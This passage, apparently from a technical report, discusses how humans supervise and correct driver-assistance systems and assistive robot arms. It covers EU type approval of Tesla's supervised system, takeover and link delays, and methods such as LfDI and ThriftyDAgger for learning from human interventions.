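Regulation 171 is written for a driver who can take over. Overriding the steering may take up to 50 N of force, about the weight of a 5 kg bag. Most drivers can easily apply that much, but many people who need a robot to lift a cup cannot. Carscoops reports that Tesla reposted a testimonial from a man with cerebral palsy who said its system let him go wherever he wanted. The article also quotes a 72-year-old owner who sees badly at night. Both use the car partly as an assistive device, but its safety still depends on their ability to correct it.

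The regulation also requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and gaze, but UNECE acknowledges that such monitoring can't directly detect when the driver's mind is wandering. A camera would catch the corridor supervisor looking at her phone, but it could miss that she was thinking about something else while facing the road. The log would then still record her not intervening as approval.

Tesla's supervised system shows how approval works in Europe. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, examined it for more than 18 months. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 1,000 test runs by RDW and data from 1.8 million km driven with the system in Europe. RDW granted provisional approval on 10 April 2026, a date that the Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), confirms. It has since required safety reports every month instead of every year.

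About a dozen countries have followed the Netherlands in approving Tesla's driver-assistance system, according to ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026). EU-wide approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. As of late November 2026, the responsible committee planned to discuss the system on 15 December, after two meetings without a vote. A rejection would also void the national approvals.

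In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator checks them once they are in use. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* notes that no authority approves driver-assistance software in advance. The regulator therefore acts through investigations and recalls. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention, and delivered the fix in a software update. In October 2025 the regulator opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using Full Self-Driving.

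### Can the policy change after each correction?

If a wheelchair user pushes the robot arm away from the bowl, the software can immediately revise its estimate of her goal from "bowl" to "cup" without changing the policy. Farhadi and colleagues describe a shared-autonomy system, ARAS, whose policy was trained on 50,000 simulated episodes and then ran on a real arm without further training. Only the system's estimate of the user's goal changed from moment to moment. In a test with 23 people, the success rate rose from 86% under manual control to 92.8% with ARAS.

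The software can also adjust a few personal settings. If her head movements regularly overshoot, it can make the control less sensitive, and if she struggles, it can give the robot's own action more weight in the arbitration. A manufacturer can test these settings in advance. For example, if that weight can only vary between 0.2 and 0.8, engineers can test the arm at both limits and several values in between, then let the software adjust the weight within that range at home.

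Retraining the policy itself is harder to justify because a neural network with millions of weights has no comparable range to test. A correction about the cup could also change how the arm approaches her face.

European rules leave very little room for a car's driving policy to retrain itself after each takeover. Regulation 171 requires the manufacturer to identify the software version, to change that identification whenever a software change alters the system's function, and to notify the authority of changes to the approved vehicle type. The authority can then extend the approval, order more tests or require a new approval. Each retraining would have to go through this process. If every car learned separately, the nearly 40,000 Teslas using the system in the Netherlands by June 2026 could soon each be running a different, untested policy.

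A European car can record a takeover, but its policy doesn't change until engineers have trained a new version and had it approved. US law doesn't require approval in advance, but manufacturers have the same practical reason to test a single version before cars drive millions of kilometres with it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes one such test, closed-loop simulation. When the simulated car brakes or swerves, the surrounding traffic reacts, so engineers can see the consequences of a new policy's actions before it is used on the road.

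Regulators are guaranteed little information about interventions. The 2024 text of Regulation 171 requires yearly figures on serious crashes, system-initiated deactivations and unresponsive drivers, but not on how often drivers overrode the system. An authority that wants to know whether a new version needs fewer corrections has to request data beyond what the regulation requires.

### Limits, checks and rollback

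Engineers can place several safeguards outside the policy, where training can't change them.

The simplest safeguard is a limit on speed or force. If the policy's output is 0.5 m/s near the user's face and the limit is 0.1 m/s, the controller moves the robot at 0.1 m/s. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so this cuts it by a factor of 25. For cars, Regulation 171 generally limits sideways acceleration in a lane to 3 m/s² and limits how suddenly it can change.

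Authorities and manufacturers still have to agree on numerical limits. Tesla's European software had let drivers set a speed up to 50% above the posted limit. According to TechCentral.ie, Tesla reduced this to 10% in a compromise with Germany, after Sweden and France raised concerns about speeding. A car going 10% over the limit has 21% more kinetic energy than it would at the limit, and at 50% over it has 125% more.

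A separate collision check tests the machine's planned path. Waymo says its cars have an independent onboard system that checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, and blocks any that break a limit or risk a collision. This checker is partly a learned system, so it needs testing too. On a robot arm, a similar check could compare the planned path with the position of the user's head.

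Both safeguards complicate the training data. If the log contains only the movement the machine carried out, a dangerous proposal that the checker blocked will look like good driving, and Sirius, for example, would train the policy to repeat it. The log therefore needs to include both the proposed action and the final one. The checks also miss some hazards. For example, a force limit does not protect against a piece of food that is too large.

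Rollback restores an earlier policy when a new one performs worse. It requires a stored copy of the old policy and a clear rule for when to return to it, such as when collisions or corrections increase. The user of an assistive arm could also have a command that restores the previous version. Because she may have adapted her movements to the new version, the switch should happen while the arm is at rest. Rollback limits how long a bad update stays in use, but it can't undo an accident that happens before the switch.

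### Do frozen releases leave faults on the road for too long?

With frozen releases, cars can keep making a mistake even after the company knows about the fault and has the corrections that would fix it. RDW's Dutch figures show about 24 million km driven with the system in roughly the first ten weeks, or about 2.4 million km a week. At that rate, a fault that occurs once every million kilometres would appear about 29 times during a twelve-week wait for a new release.

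But an untested fix would spread just as quickly. If it caused a new fault once every 100,000 km, that fault would occur 24 times a week and exceed the old fault's twelve-week total within nine days. The human correction that prompted the fix may also have been unnecessary.

This reply depends on the tests finding the new fault. RDW's European data cover 1.8 million km of driving. Over that distance, a fault that occurs once every 100,000 km would appear about 18 times, but one that occurs once every million km would appear about twice, and engineers could easily miss it. Testing therefore protects best against updates that introduce frequent faults. The case for waiting is weaker when the known fault is serious and the new version differs little from the old.

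The company can also reduce the danger before the full fix is ready, by no longer offering the system on the type of road where the fault occurs or by lowering its maximum speed there. These changes need testing too, but their effects are much easier to predict than those of a retrained policy. Regulation 171 requires the manufacturer to investigate serious crashes with the system on and, if the system was a likely cause, to tell the authority what it will change.

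The case for changing early is stronger for an assistive arm than for a car. A bad adjustment puts only the user and the people around her at risk, and she can agree to an adjustment and notice its effect the same day. If she had to wait twelve weeks, she would eat about 250 meals with a spoon that stops too far from her mouth. The arm should be able to correct that distance within a tested range after the first few meals. Changes to its force limit, or to how it moves once the spoon is inside her mouth, should wait for a tested release, as changes to a car would.

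## How quickly must the human, the machine and the learning respond?

A wheelchair user may have weeks to find out whether an update to her robot arm was a good one, but only seconds to stop the arm when it goes wrong. Four delays matter here:

- Control lag is the time between a person's input and the machine's response.
- Reaction time is how long the person takes to notice a mistake, decide what to do and act.
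- Link delay is the time that video and commands spend travelling between the machine and a remote supervisor.
- Learning delay is the time until a correction changes the policy.

Control lag, reaction time and link delay determine whether a single intervention comes in time, and learning delay determines how often the person has to repeat it.

### Control lag

Before a robot arm under shared autonomy responds to the joystick, its software must read the signal, smooth out any tremor, update its estimate of the user's goal and combine the user's input with its own. The motors then need time to change the arm's speed. Smoothing alone can add a noticeable lag. If the software averages the signal over the last 0.2 seconds, the smoothed signal trails the user's hand by about 0.1 seconds. A longer average would suit someone with a stronger tremor, but the arm would respond more slowly.

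How much lag a user can tolerate depends on the arm's speed and the precision of the task. With a lag of 0.2 seconds, an arm moving at 0.1 m/s travels another 2 cm after the user tries to stop it. That extra distance is a problem at the user's lips, though it hardly matters halfway across a table. Lag also leads users to overcorrect. They push the stick, see no change and push harder, so the arm overshoots.

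A learned policy adds its own lag because it issues actions at intervals. The arm in the Sirius experiments carried out about 15 actions in 2 seconds, so an input could wait up to about 0.13 seconds for the next action. Action chunking lengthens the wait. If that arm committed to eight actions at a time, it could take about a second to respond, unless the override interrupted the chunk.

In most cars the steering wheel is mechanically linked to the front wheels, so the driver's turn takes effect almost at once, but the software can be slower to register it. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using driver-assistance systems on ordinary roads. They selected 6,206 that happened while the car was keeping its lane or following another car, leaving out planned turns, lane changes and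 stops at red lights. In 65.6% of the takeovers by braking or steering, the driver had begun the action before the system disengaged. Engineers who treat everything before the disengagement as the policy's driving would therefore often attribute the start of the driver's correction to the policy.

### Reaction time

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's request, such as a chime, to the driver's first deliberate input, which is commonly defined as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites a meta-analysis of 520 cases in which takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The 19.79-second value is an outlier. According to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated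 Driving* (2021), which used data from the same meta-analysis, no other value was above 8.7 seconds. Each value is an average for a group of drivers, so individual drivers can be slower.

Drivers of real cars seem to take over faster than people in laboratory studies. Liang and colleagues also cite 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, which took 1.14 seconds on average. These drivers were probably faster because manufacturers pay test drivers to watch the road, while many of the laboratory studies gave people something else to do.

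A few takeovers last much longer than the rest, so the average takeover time is a poor guide to the slowest drivers. Wang and Zhou note that Eriksson and Stanton measured times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers take over sooner when the situation is urgent or the request comes as a sound or vibration, and later when they are holding a device or looking away from the road. Age had no consistent effect.

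A person who supervises a learned policy often gets no request to take over, because the policy hasn't detected its own mistake. Published takeover times therefore underestimate how long this kind of supervisor needs. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, linked alerts to 64.7% shorter takeover times. An alert can also come too late to help. In the road tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, one car issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and another 0.47 seconds before.

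The Sirius operator's reaction time of about 2 seconds is a rough guide to how quickly people can intervene when a robot arm makes a mistake. A wheelchair user might notice a mistake sooner than that operator because she is steering the arm herself, but she may need longer to act on it, especially with a sip-and-puff device.

### Link delay

A driver in the car or a user beside her robot arm can respond without communication delay. With a remote supervisor, the video takes time to arrive, and the response takes time to reach the car. This delay matters most in remote driving, where a person steers and brakes from a distance. Most robotaxi companies use remote assistance instead. When the car's software cannot confidently choose what to do, a person answers a question or suggests a path, and the software keeps driving.

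In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven operators of automated vehicles about their remote staff. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) compares their answers, including these one-way delays in milliseconds:

| Operator | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 | – |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 | – |
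| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 back to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 m/s covers 9 metres in that time. The office found no established threshold or federal standard for remote assistance.

The operators argue that remote assistance doesn't need to be fast. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers its request. Waymo's letter puts the average time from request to advice at "a matter of seconds", most of which must be the person's reading and thinking. The car keeps driving while it waits and usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) compares its link delay to the blink of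 an eye, and the extra 100 milliseconds to the Philippines are minor in an exchange that takes seconds. Staffing could matter more, because a fault that affects many cars at once could create a queue. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about 70 Waymo agents are on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

Advice can also be wrong even when it arrives quickly. All seven companies told Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Markey's office asks whether link delay contributed, but the answer remains unknown.

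Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take control only when the car is stationary or nearly so, and can then drive it at no more than 10 mph. At that speed the car moves 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, compared with 9 metres at motorway speed. Waymo has a tool that lets staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but by February 2026 Waymo had used it only in training.

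A new California law will regulate robotaxis from July 2028, according to Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026). The state's motor vehicle department will set response times that companies must meet. People who drive robotaxis remotely must be based in the US and hold a US licence. Companies can also be fined if a robotaxi obstructs emergency services for more than 30 minutes.

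### Is there enough time to intervene?

An intervention can be relied on to prevent harm only if

time from visible error to harm > noticing + deciding + transmission + recovery

Recovery lasts from the person's first input until the danger has passed, so it includes the control lag.

Suppose a car drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s with 0.9 metres between it and the kerb. It will hit the kerb in 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 seconds. Now suppose an assistive arm moves at 0.1 m/s towards a glass 0.3 metres away. It will reach the glass in 3 seconds, and it can simply stop. With illustrative values for the other terms, in seconds, the sums are:

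| | Driver in the car | Remote driver | User of the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to harm | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Noticing | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Deciding and acting | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Transmission | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Recovery | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Time to spare | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.9 |

The driver takes 1.1 seconds to notice and act, which is close to the manufacturers' average, and the arm user takes 2 seconds, the same as the Sirius operator. The remote driver has a delay of 0.25 seconds each way, similar to the delay for Waymo's staff in the Philippines, although Waymo doesn't let them drive.

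The condition is a little too strict for the car, because the drift slows during the recovery. If the steering removes the drift at 1 m/s², the car moves another 12.5 cm towards the kerb rather than 25 cm, which gives the driver an extra quarter of a second. The driver in the car then has 0.45 seconds to spare, but the remote driver is still slightly too late. A driver who needed the laboratory average of 2.72 seconds would hit the kerb before turning the wheel.

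Half a second of recovery is enough to stop the drift but not to regain full control. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to react to a request and another 3.89 seconds to regain control, with a maximum of 21.2 seconds. Danger often increases during this period. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing in on the car ahead when the system disengaged. They calculated the time to collision, which is how long the cars would take to touch if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of cases, the minimum time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the disengagement than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after the disengagement.

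*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites experiments in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds of warning but most safely with 7. Liang and colleagues recommend that the car predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer. The buffer shouldn't be too long, since drivers may dismiss a very early request to take over as a false alarm.

The arm no longer leaves enough time to intervene when it is close to the body. A fork 3 cm from the user's lip and moving at 0.1 m/s arrives in 0.3 seconds, before anyone could react, so limits on speed and force have to protect the user. Slowing the fork to 0.01 m/s would restore the full 3 seconds. Tesla's 10 mph limit gives its remote drivers more time in the same way.

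### Learning delay

When a user pushes an assistive arm, the arm can revise its estimate of her goal at once, using the timing of the push as one clue. Changing its policy takes longer. In the laboratory, a policy change can take minutes, as it did in RLIF's peg task. In homes and on roads, the delay depends mostly on how much testing and approval the change needs.

Automation can shorten some of this work for cars. Waymo uses an AI "critic" to look for poor driving in the millions of miles its cars cover each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles, so engineers can focus on the hardest cases. According to Motional's letter, paths that a person has reviewed through remote assistance can become training data for the whole fleet. None of the seven companies told Markey how many days pass between a correction and a new release.

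Motional gave one long-term figure, which is that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. It credits better lane changes and avoidance manoeuvres for the drop. Because the figure is a share of all interactions, it doesn't show how much the total number fell. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the recorded advice.

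The longer the system takes to learn, the more work the person has to do. With 20 spoonfuls a meal, the user whose spoon stops too far from her mouth would make about 5,000 corrections in twelve weeks, but only 60 if an update arrived after the first day. The extra corrections would add little information to the training data, since nearly all of them would show the same thing.

### Why late interventions teach the wrong lesson

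Intervention delay is the time between the machine's first mistake and the person's intervention. It can be much longer than her reaction time, because she may not be looking or may choose to wait.

When a person intervenes late, the policy learns only how to escape the danger. If a safety driver grabs the wheel 20 cm from the kerb, a policy trained with HG-DAgger learns to swerve there, but it gets no example of the gentle correction that would have stopped the drift early. Engineers can partly repair such driving data by shifting the logged corrections to an earlier moment.

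Zhu and colleagues saw several kinds of delay in their experiments with human supervisors. Supervisors sometimes didn't react in time, noticed the policy slowly going wrong but waited to see whether it would recover, or took over too late to prevent a crash. Zhu and colleagues also expect delays to grow as a policy improves, because people trust it more and watch it less. The corrections could therefore become less useful as the policy gets better.

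Penalising the policy for every takeover is not a reliable solution. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) tested this in simulation by giving a car the same penalty for each takeover, and the car learned to stay where it was. Badly timed takeovers were the suspected cause. The paper's own method penalised a takeover less when the car's action was similar to the person's, which helped to prevent the car from staying still.

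EIL marks the steps in a window before each takeover as faulty, and these labels also become less reliable as the delay grows. A short window leaves the start of the drift labeled as good driving, while a long one catches the drift but also marks steps where the car was driving well as faulty.

### Learning from Delayed Interventions

Zhu and colleagues designed Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI) to work out which steps in a long window caused the takeover. LfDI assumes that the supervisor has a private sense of how bad each action is, written as a cost c*(s, a) for action a in state s. She adds up the cost over the last w steps and intervenes when the total exceeds her threshold α:

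intervene at step t if Σ c*(sᵢ, aᵢ) > α, summed from i = t − w to t

A distracted supervisor has a higher threshold for intervening than an attentive one. For example, if each step of a drift adds 2 toward the threshold, a supervisor with a threshold of 20 intervenes at the 11th step and one with a threshold of 50 at the 26th. A single very bad action can exceed either threshold.

People are poor at estimating such numbers, so the supervisor only chooses one of four levels for each intervention:

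1. The policy made a minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown.
2. It made a serious mistake, such as one that would have led to a crash within 10 steps.
3. It was about to crash, and only an immediate intervention could prevent it.
4. It had already crashed, or the supervisor took over but couldn't save it.

She can do this after all the driving is finished. Runs without a supervisor can also be used, and any that end in a crash automatically get level 4.

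LfDI then cuts the runs into segments of w steps and compares them in pairs. Suppose segment A ended in an intervention at level 2, while segment B passed without one at level 1. A's total cost must have exceeded level 2 and B's must have stayed within level 1, so A was worse. If A ended in an intervention at level 1 and B passed at level 3, the comparison is inconclusive, because a distracted supervisor might have allowed worse behaviour in B. LfDI therefore uses a pair only if A's level is at least as high as B's. This is a form of preference learning, which trains on judgements that one behaviour is better than another, although the supervisor never has to compare the segments herself.

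A neural network learns a cost c(s, a) that fits these comparisons. If C(A) and C(B) are the network's total costs for the two segments, the predicted probability that A is worse is:

P(A worse than B) = exp(C(A)) / (exp(C(A)) + exp(C(B)))

The preference loss is −ln P for each pair in which A was worse. With C(A) = 3 and C(B) = 1, P is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the network's totals were swapped, P would be 0.12 and the loss 2.13. Identifying the faulty steps within a segment takes many comparisons. Driving in the middle of the lane appears in segments with and without interventions, so it can't explain the difference, but drifting appears mostly in segments that end in an intervention.

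Comparisons alone leave too much freedom in the scale of the costs. LfDI therefore takes steps where the expert was driving, adds random noise ε to her action a*, and trains the network to predict a cost equal to the size of the noise. If the noise changes her steering by 0.1, the cost should be 0.1. The full cost loss is:

L_cost = β · L_pref + (c(s, a* + ε) − ‖ε‖)² + λ‖θ‖²

β sets the weight of the comparisons, and the last term keeps the network's weights θ small. Once the cost network is trained, LfDI trains the policy π from scratch by minimising:

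L_π = c(s, π(s))² + ‖π(s) − a*‖² + λ_π‖θ_π‖²

The middle term is behaviour cloning and applies only where the expert acted. The cost term applies everywhere, including the early part of the drift, where there is no expert action to copy. There, the policy learns to choose actions with a lower predicted cost. If the costs are too high, the policy becomes overcautious, so engineers must balance them against progress on the task.

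### How well LfDI worked

Zhu and colleagues tested LfDI with human experts, who controlled acceleration and steering in highway-env, a simple two-dimensional traffic simulator. The main task was to drive as far as possible along a busy four-lane highway. A run ended early if the car crashed or left the road.

| Method | Share of highway runs terminated | Distance (simulator units) |
|---|---|---|
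| LfDI | 0.34 | 928 |
| LfDI, no unsupervised runs | 0.50 | 833 |
| LfDI, noisy labels | 0.58 | 706 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 510 |
| EIL | 1.00 | 130 |

LfDI drove slightly more slowly than HG-DAgger, at 2.23 against 2.34 units per second. Part of its advantage came from extra information, since the full version also learned from unsupervised runs. Without those runs, its termination rate was still far lower than HG-DAgger's, at 0.50 against 0.85, but it still had delay labels that HG-DAgger lacked. For the noisy labels, the researchers replaced the expert's judgement of the actual delay with the delay level they had asked her to aim for. This raised the termination rate from 0.34 to 0.58, which shows that her judgement was valuable. Removing the term that adds noise to the expert's actions had an even larger effect, with 99% of runs terminating.

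The benefit was smaller on the other two driving tasks. On a roundabout, LfDI's termination rate was 0.24, compared with 0.36 for HG-DAgger. At an intersection, the rates were 0.40 and 0.45, and the two methods completed the task about equally often. Other cars in the simulator sometimes crashed into each other and blocked the intersection, which limited how well any method could do. The highway task also had the most interventions, over 2,200, which gave LfDI more to learn from.

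These experiments compare methods and don't isolate the effect of delay. To measure that effect, Zhu and colleagues used Humanoid, a simulated walking robot too complex for a person to control. An oracle, a program with access to an expert policy, decided when to intervene and supplied the corrections. The researchers trained HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size with different average delays. It learned less from late corrections, earning a reward of 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones.

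On a dataset with long delays and only 150 interventions, LfDI scored 3,863 and HG-DAgger 3,344, so LfDI recovered more than half of the loss. However, the scores varied by about 300 points, and a method that learned from direct comparisons between segments came close, at 3,739. The oracle also intervened according to LfDI's own model, whenever the accumulated error passed a threshold. Someone looking at her phone may instead miss a serious mistake and then look up during a minor one. The delay label can correct for some of this, but only if she can tell afterwards how late she was.

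Zhu and colleagues suggest that future systems could estimate the delay automatically. Wang and Zhou's takeover data suggest one way to do this in a car. They fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over. The model relied mainly on how fast the gap to the car ahead was closing relative to the size of the gap. They then used it to simulate one second of human driving, starting from moments when the automation was still in control. The more urgent the real approach was compared with the simulated one, the more likely the automation was to disengage soon afterwards. Engineers might use this comparison to estimate when a mistake began without asking the driver. The model would work only for following another car, so a drift towards the kerb or an arm reaching for the wrong cup would need a different one.

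## What do interventions cost the user, and who should start them?

LfDI's supervisor watches the car, takes over when necessary and then grades her own interventions. These tasks all add to user burden, which is the physical effort, attention, time and annoyance involved in supervising and correcting a machine. For a wheelchair user, the burden comes mainly from making each correction, because her robot arm can make seven separate movements and her joystick controls at most three of them. A driver can correct a car with one turn of the wheel, but has to watch the road for hours in case a correction is necessary.

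### Mode switching on a robot arm

To pick up a cup, a gripper has to move in three directions, rotate about three axes, and open and close. A joystick that tilts along two axes and twists can control only three of these seven movements at once. The software therefore groups them into modes, such as moving the gripper, turning the wrist, and opening and closing the fingers, and the user presses a button to change mode. Head arrays (switches or sensors around the headrest) and sip-and-puff devices usually control fewer movements at a time, so they need more modes.

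Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa (2016), in *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, interviewed three people who used a JACO robot arm at home every day. All three had difficulty changing modes. Basic tasks such as eating took so many movements that the users often gave up and relied on a carer. They also had to concentrate to remember which mode the arm was in.

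The researchers then timed six non-disabled people as they used a similar arm to dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew a jar. Changing modes took up 17.4% of their time. Each change took between 1 and 3.2 seconds on average, depending on which modes they switched between. They did not get noticeably faster with practice, even after half an hour and an average of more than 100 changes.

These seconds add up for someone who makes the same correction every day. The user whose spoon stopped too far from her mouth made about 5,000 corrections in twelve weeks. If each one had also required her to tilt the spoon, she would have had to switch from moving the gripper to turning it and back again. Together, those two switches took about 4 seconds in the study, so she would have spent more than five and a half hours on mode switching alone.

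She may well need longer than the people in the study, who had full use of their hands. The grant abstract for CPS-VO's *Learning control sharing strategies for assistive cyber-physical systems* describes switching modes as cumbersome with a joystick and prohibitive with devices that control one movement at a time. *Independence in the Home* (2023) followed Henry, a man with quadriplegia who does not speak and who controlled a mobile robot with head movements. He changed modes with a single, double, triple or long press of a mouse button, and the researchers revised these patterns twice during the study. One mode switched off the head control so he could move his head freely. Without that mode, a log of his head movements would mix commands to the robot with glances around the room.

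### How expensive corrections affect the training data

Some people take a longer route to avoid slow mode changes. In another of Herlant and colleagues' experiments, online participants steered a dot around obstacles, using one mode for vertical movement and another for horizontal. On one map, the shortest route was through a diagonal tunnel that required many mode changes. Nearly everyone used the tunnel when changes were instant, but some people went around the obstacle when each change took one or two seconds.

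Only five people steered on that map, but the result suggests a risk in cloning corrections from a robot arm. The recorded path may be the one that needed the fewest button presses, and a policy that copies it will take the same detour even though it doesn't use the buttons.

The effort of intervening also affects when people intervene. As in MILE's formula, a user who finds it hard to intervene lets worse behaviour pass, so her silence is weaker evidence that the arm is doing well. If she stops eating with the robot altogether, her meals no longer provide data to learn from.

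Better controls can reduce the user's effort before any learning takes place. *Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2025) lets the user swing the gripper to point at something and then drive it forward in that direction. Eleven non-disabled people used it to move a banana, pour cereal and open a cabinet. They averaged 7.4 mode changes and 76.8 seconds per task, compared with 11.1 changes and 111.9 seconds under standard control. A learned control scheme with no modes was the slowest, at 126.8 seconds, and people found it less intuitive. So fewer mode changes don't help much if the user can't predict how the stick will move the gripper.

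The software can also do some of the switching. *In Time and Space* (2023) tested two adaptive control schemes that cut the average number of mode changes from 19.6 to between 9 and 10. Participants' workload ratings fell from 34 to about 23 on a 100-point scale. *LAMS* (2025) uses a large language model to choose the mode. When the user intervenes by changing the mode manually, the system can learn from the change, so its choices improve as the user repeats a task. Users made fewer manual switches with *LAMS* than with the alternatives, and the number fell faster than with a version that could not improve.

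### Watching a car

Suppose a car needs its driver to intervene once every 500 km. At 100 km/h, the driver watches for five hours and then steers for a few seconds. If engineers make interventions ten times rarer, the driver watches for 50 hours between them. The same improvement in a robot arm would save its user nine corrections out of ten, but it saves the driver hardly any work, because the driver still has to watch all the time.

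People are poor at watching for rare events. Psychologists began to study the problem during the Second World War because radar operators missed more signals the longer they watched the screen. Driving adds distractions such as passengers and mobile phones.

A driver also has to know what to watch for. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) put an experienced safety driver in a real self-driving car on a closed course and a private lot. A screen showed which situations the car's planner had recognised, such as "close to another vehicle" or "approaching stopped vehicle". When the car stopped beside a traffic cone, the driver blamed the cone. The screen suggested instead that the planner had wrongly detected a stopped vehicle, and when the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place.

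The car also stopped safely for a cyclist in every test, but the screen showed the probability of a cyclist as below 1%. The driver noticed and began to switch the automation on at lower speeds. This caution was justified because the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and chose paths that would have hit the rider. Only a separate set of rules stopped the car.

In an online follow-up, 120 people judged the driver's original, mistaken explanations. Those who had seen the planner's reasons agreed with the mistakes much less than those who had not, with average ratings of 3.37 and 5.46. In tests on recorded driving, however, the screen's average precision was 23%, so most of the situations it reported were not there. The experiment shows that information can change how a driver supervises, but Kenny and colleagues did not measure how well drivers stay attentive over hours of ordinary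 driving.

### Human-gated and robot-gated control

Human-gated control, as in HG-DAgger, requires someone to watch all the time. Under robot-gated control, the machine asks for help and the person can do something else in between. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, developed a robot-gated method and used this formula for the supervisor's burden:

B = C × (L + I)

C is the number of times the person has to take control, L is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and I is the average number of actions the person takes each time. Both L and I are measured in time steps. If a person takes over 8 times, loses 10 steps each time and acts for 20, the burden is 8 × (10 + 20) = 240 steps.

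ThriftyDAgger hands control to the person when a state fails either of two tests:

- **Novelty.** As in HG-DAgger, wide disagreement within an ensemble of networks suggests that the state is unlike anything in the training data.
- **Risk.** A separate network estimates the chance that the policy will complete the task from this state, counting distant success for slightly less. The risk is 1 minus this estimate.

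The risk test is meant to catch states that are familiar but still dangerous. Hoque and colleagues give the example of moving a fork close to someone's mouth. A robot may have done this hundreds of times, so the networks agree, but a small error could still cause harm. A much larger error in open space may be harmless.

In ThriftyDAgger, the supervisor sets a budget for help, such as 1% of time steps. The algorithm then sets a novelty threshold and a risk threshold, each so that only 1% of the states the robot has visited score higher. Because either test can trigger a request, the total can exceed the budget. In the main simulation, novelty triggered a switch on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%, for a total of nearly 2%.

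The robot requests help when its risk is in the top 1%, but the rule for handing control back is stricter. The policy keeps computing actions while the person is in control, and it resumes only when its action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median for the states it has visited. With a single risk threshold, control could flip back and forth.

### How well ThriftyDAgger worked

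In simulation, a robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. After training, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts without help, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for plain behaviour cloning. Removing either the novelty test or the risk test reduced ThriftyDAgger's successes to 49.

ThriftyDAgger's higher success rate came with more work for the human. In successful training runs, it took an average of 43.6 human actions per run, compared with 20.3 for HG-DAgger, though it interrupted less often (0.88 times per run compared with 1.49). By the burden formula, ThriftyDAgger burdened the human less only if each switch added more than about 38 time steps. The extra human actions also gave it more data to learn from, which may explain part of its higher success rate. On a real surgical robot that routed a cable around pegs, the two methods needed similar amounts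 of human control and did about equally well. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10.

Hoque and colleagues then asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once. With the robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game until a robot asked for help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots instead of playing the game. The study also included SafeDAgger, which asks for help when it predicts that the person would act differently from the robot, and LazyDAgger, a version of SafeDAgger that encourages longer and less frequent interventions. The burden column below applies the formula with an assumed switching cost of 10 steps.

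| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Burden if L = 10 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 304 | 5.1 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 455 | 3.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 320 | 5.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 258 | 9.2 |

ThriftyDAgger's users completed 80% more robot tasks than the next best group and found 58% more pairs of cards than LazyDAgger's users. Participants found HG-DAgger more frustrating and mentally demanding than LazyDAgger, even though they had no card game to play while using it and its burden was slightly lower by the formula. The formula counts watching as no burden, but watching probably tired them. A formula of this kind would therefore greatly underestimate the burden on a driver.

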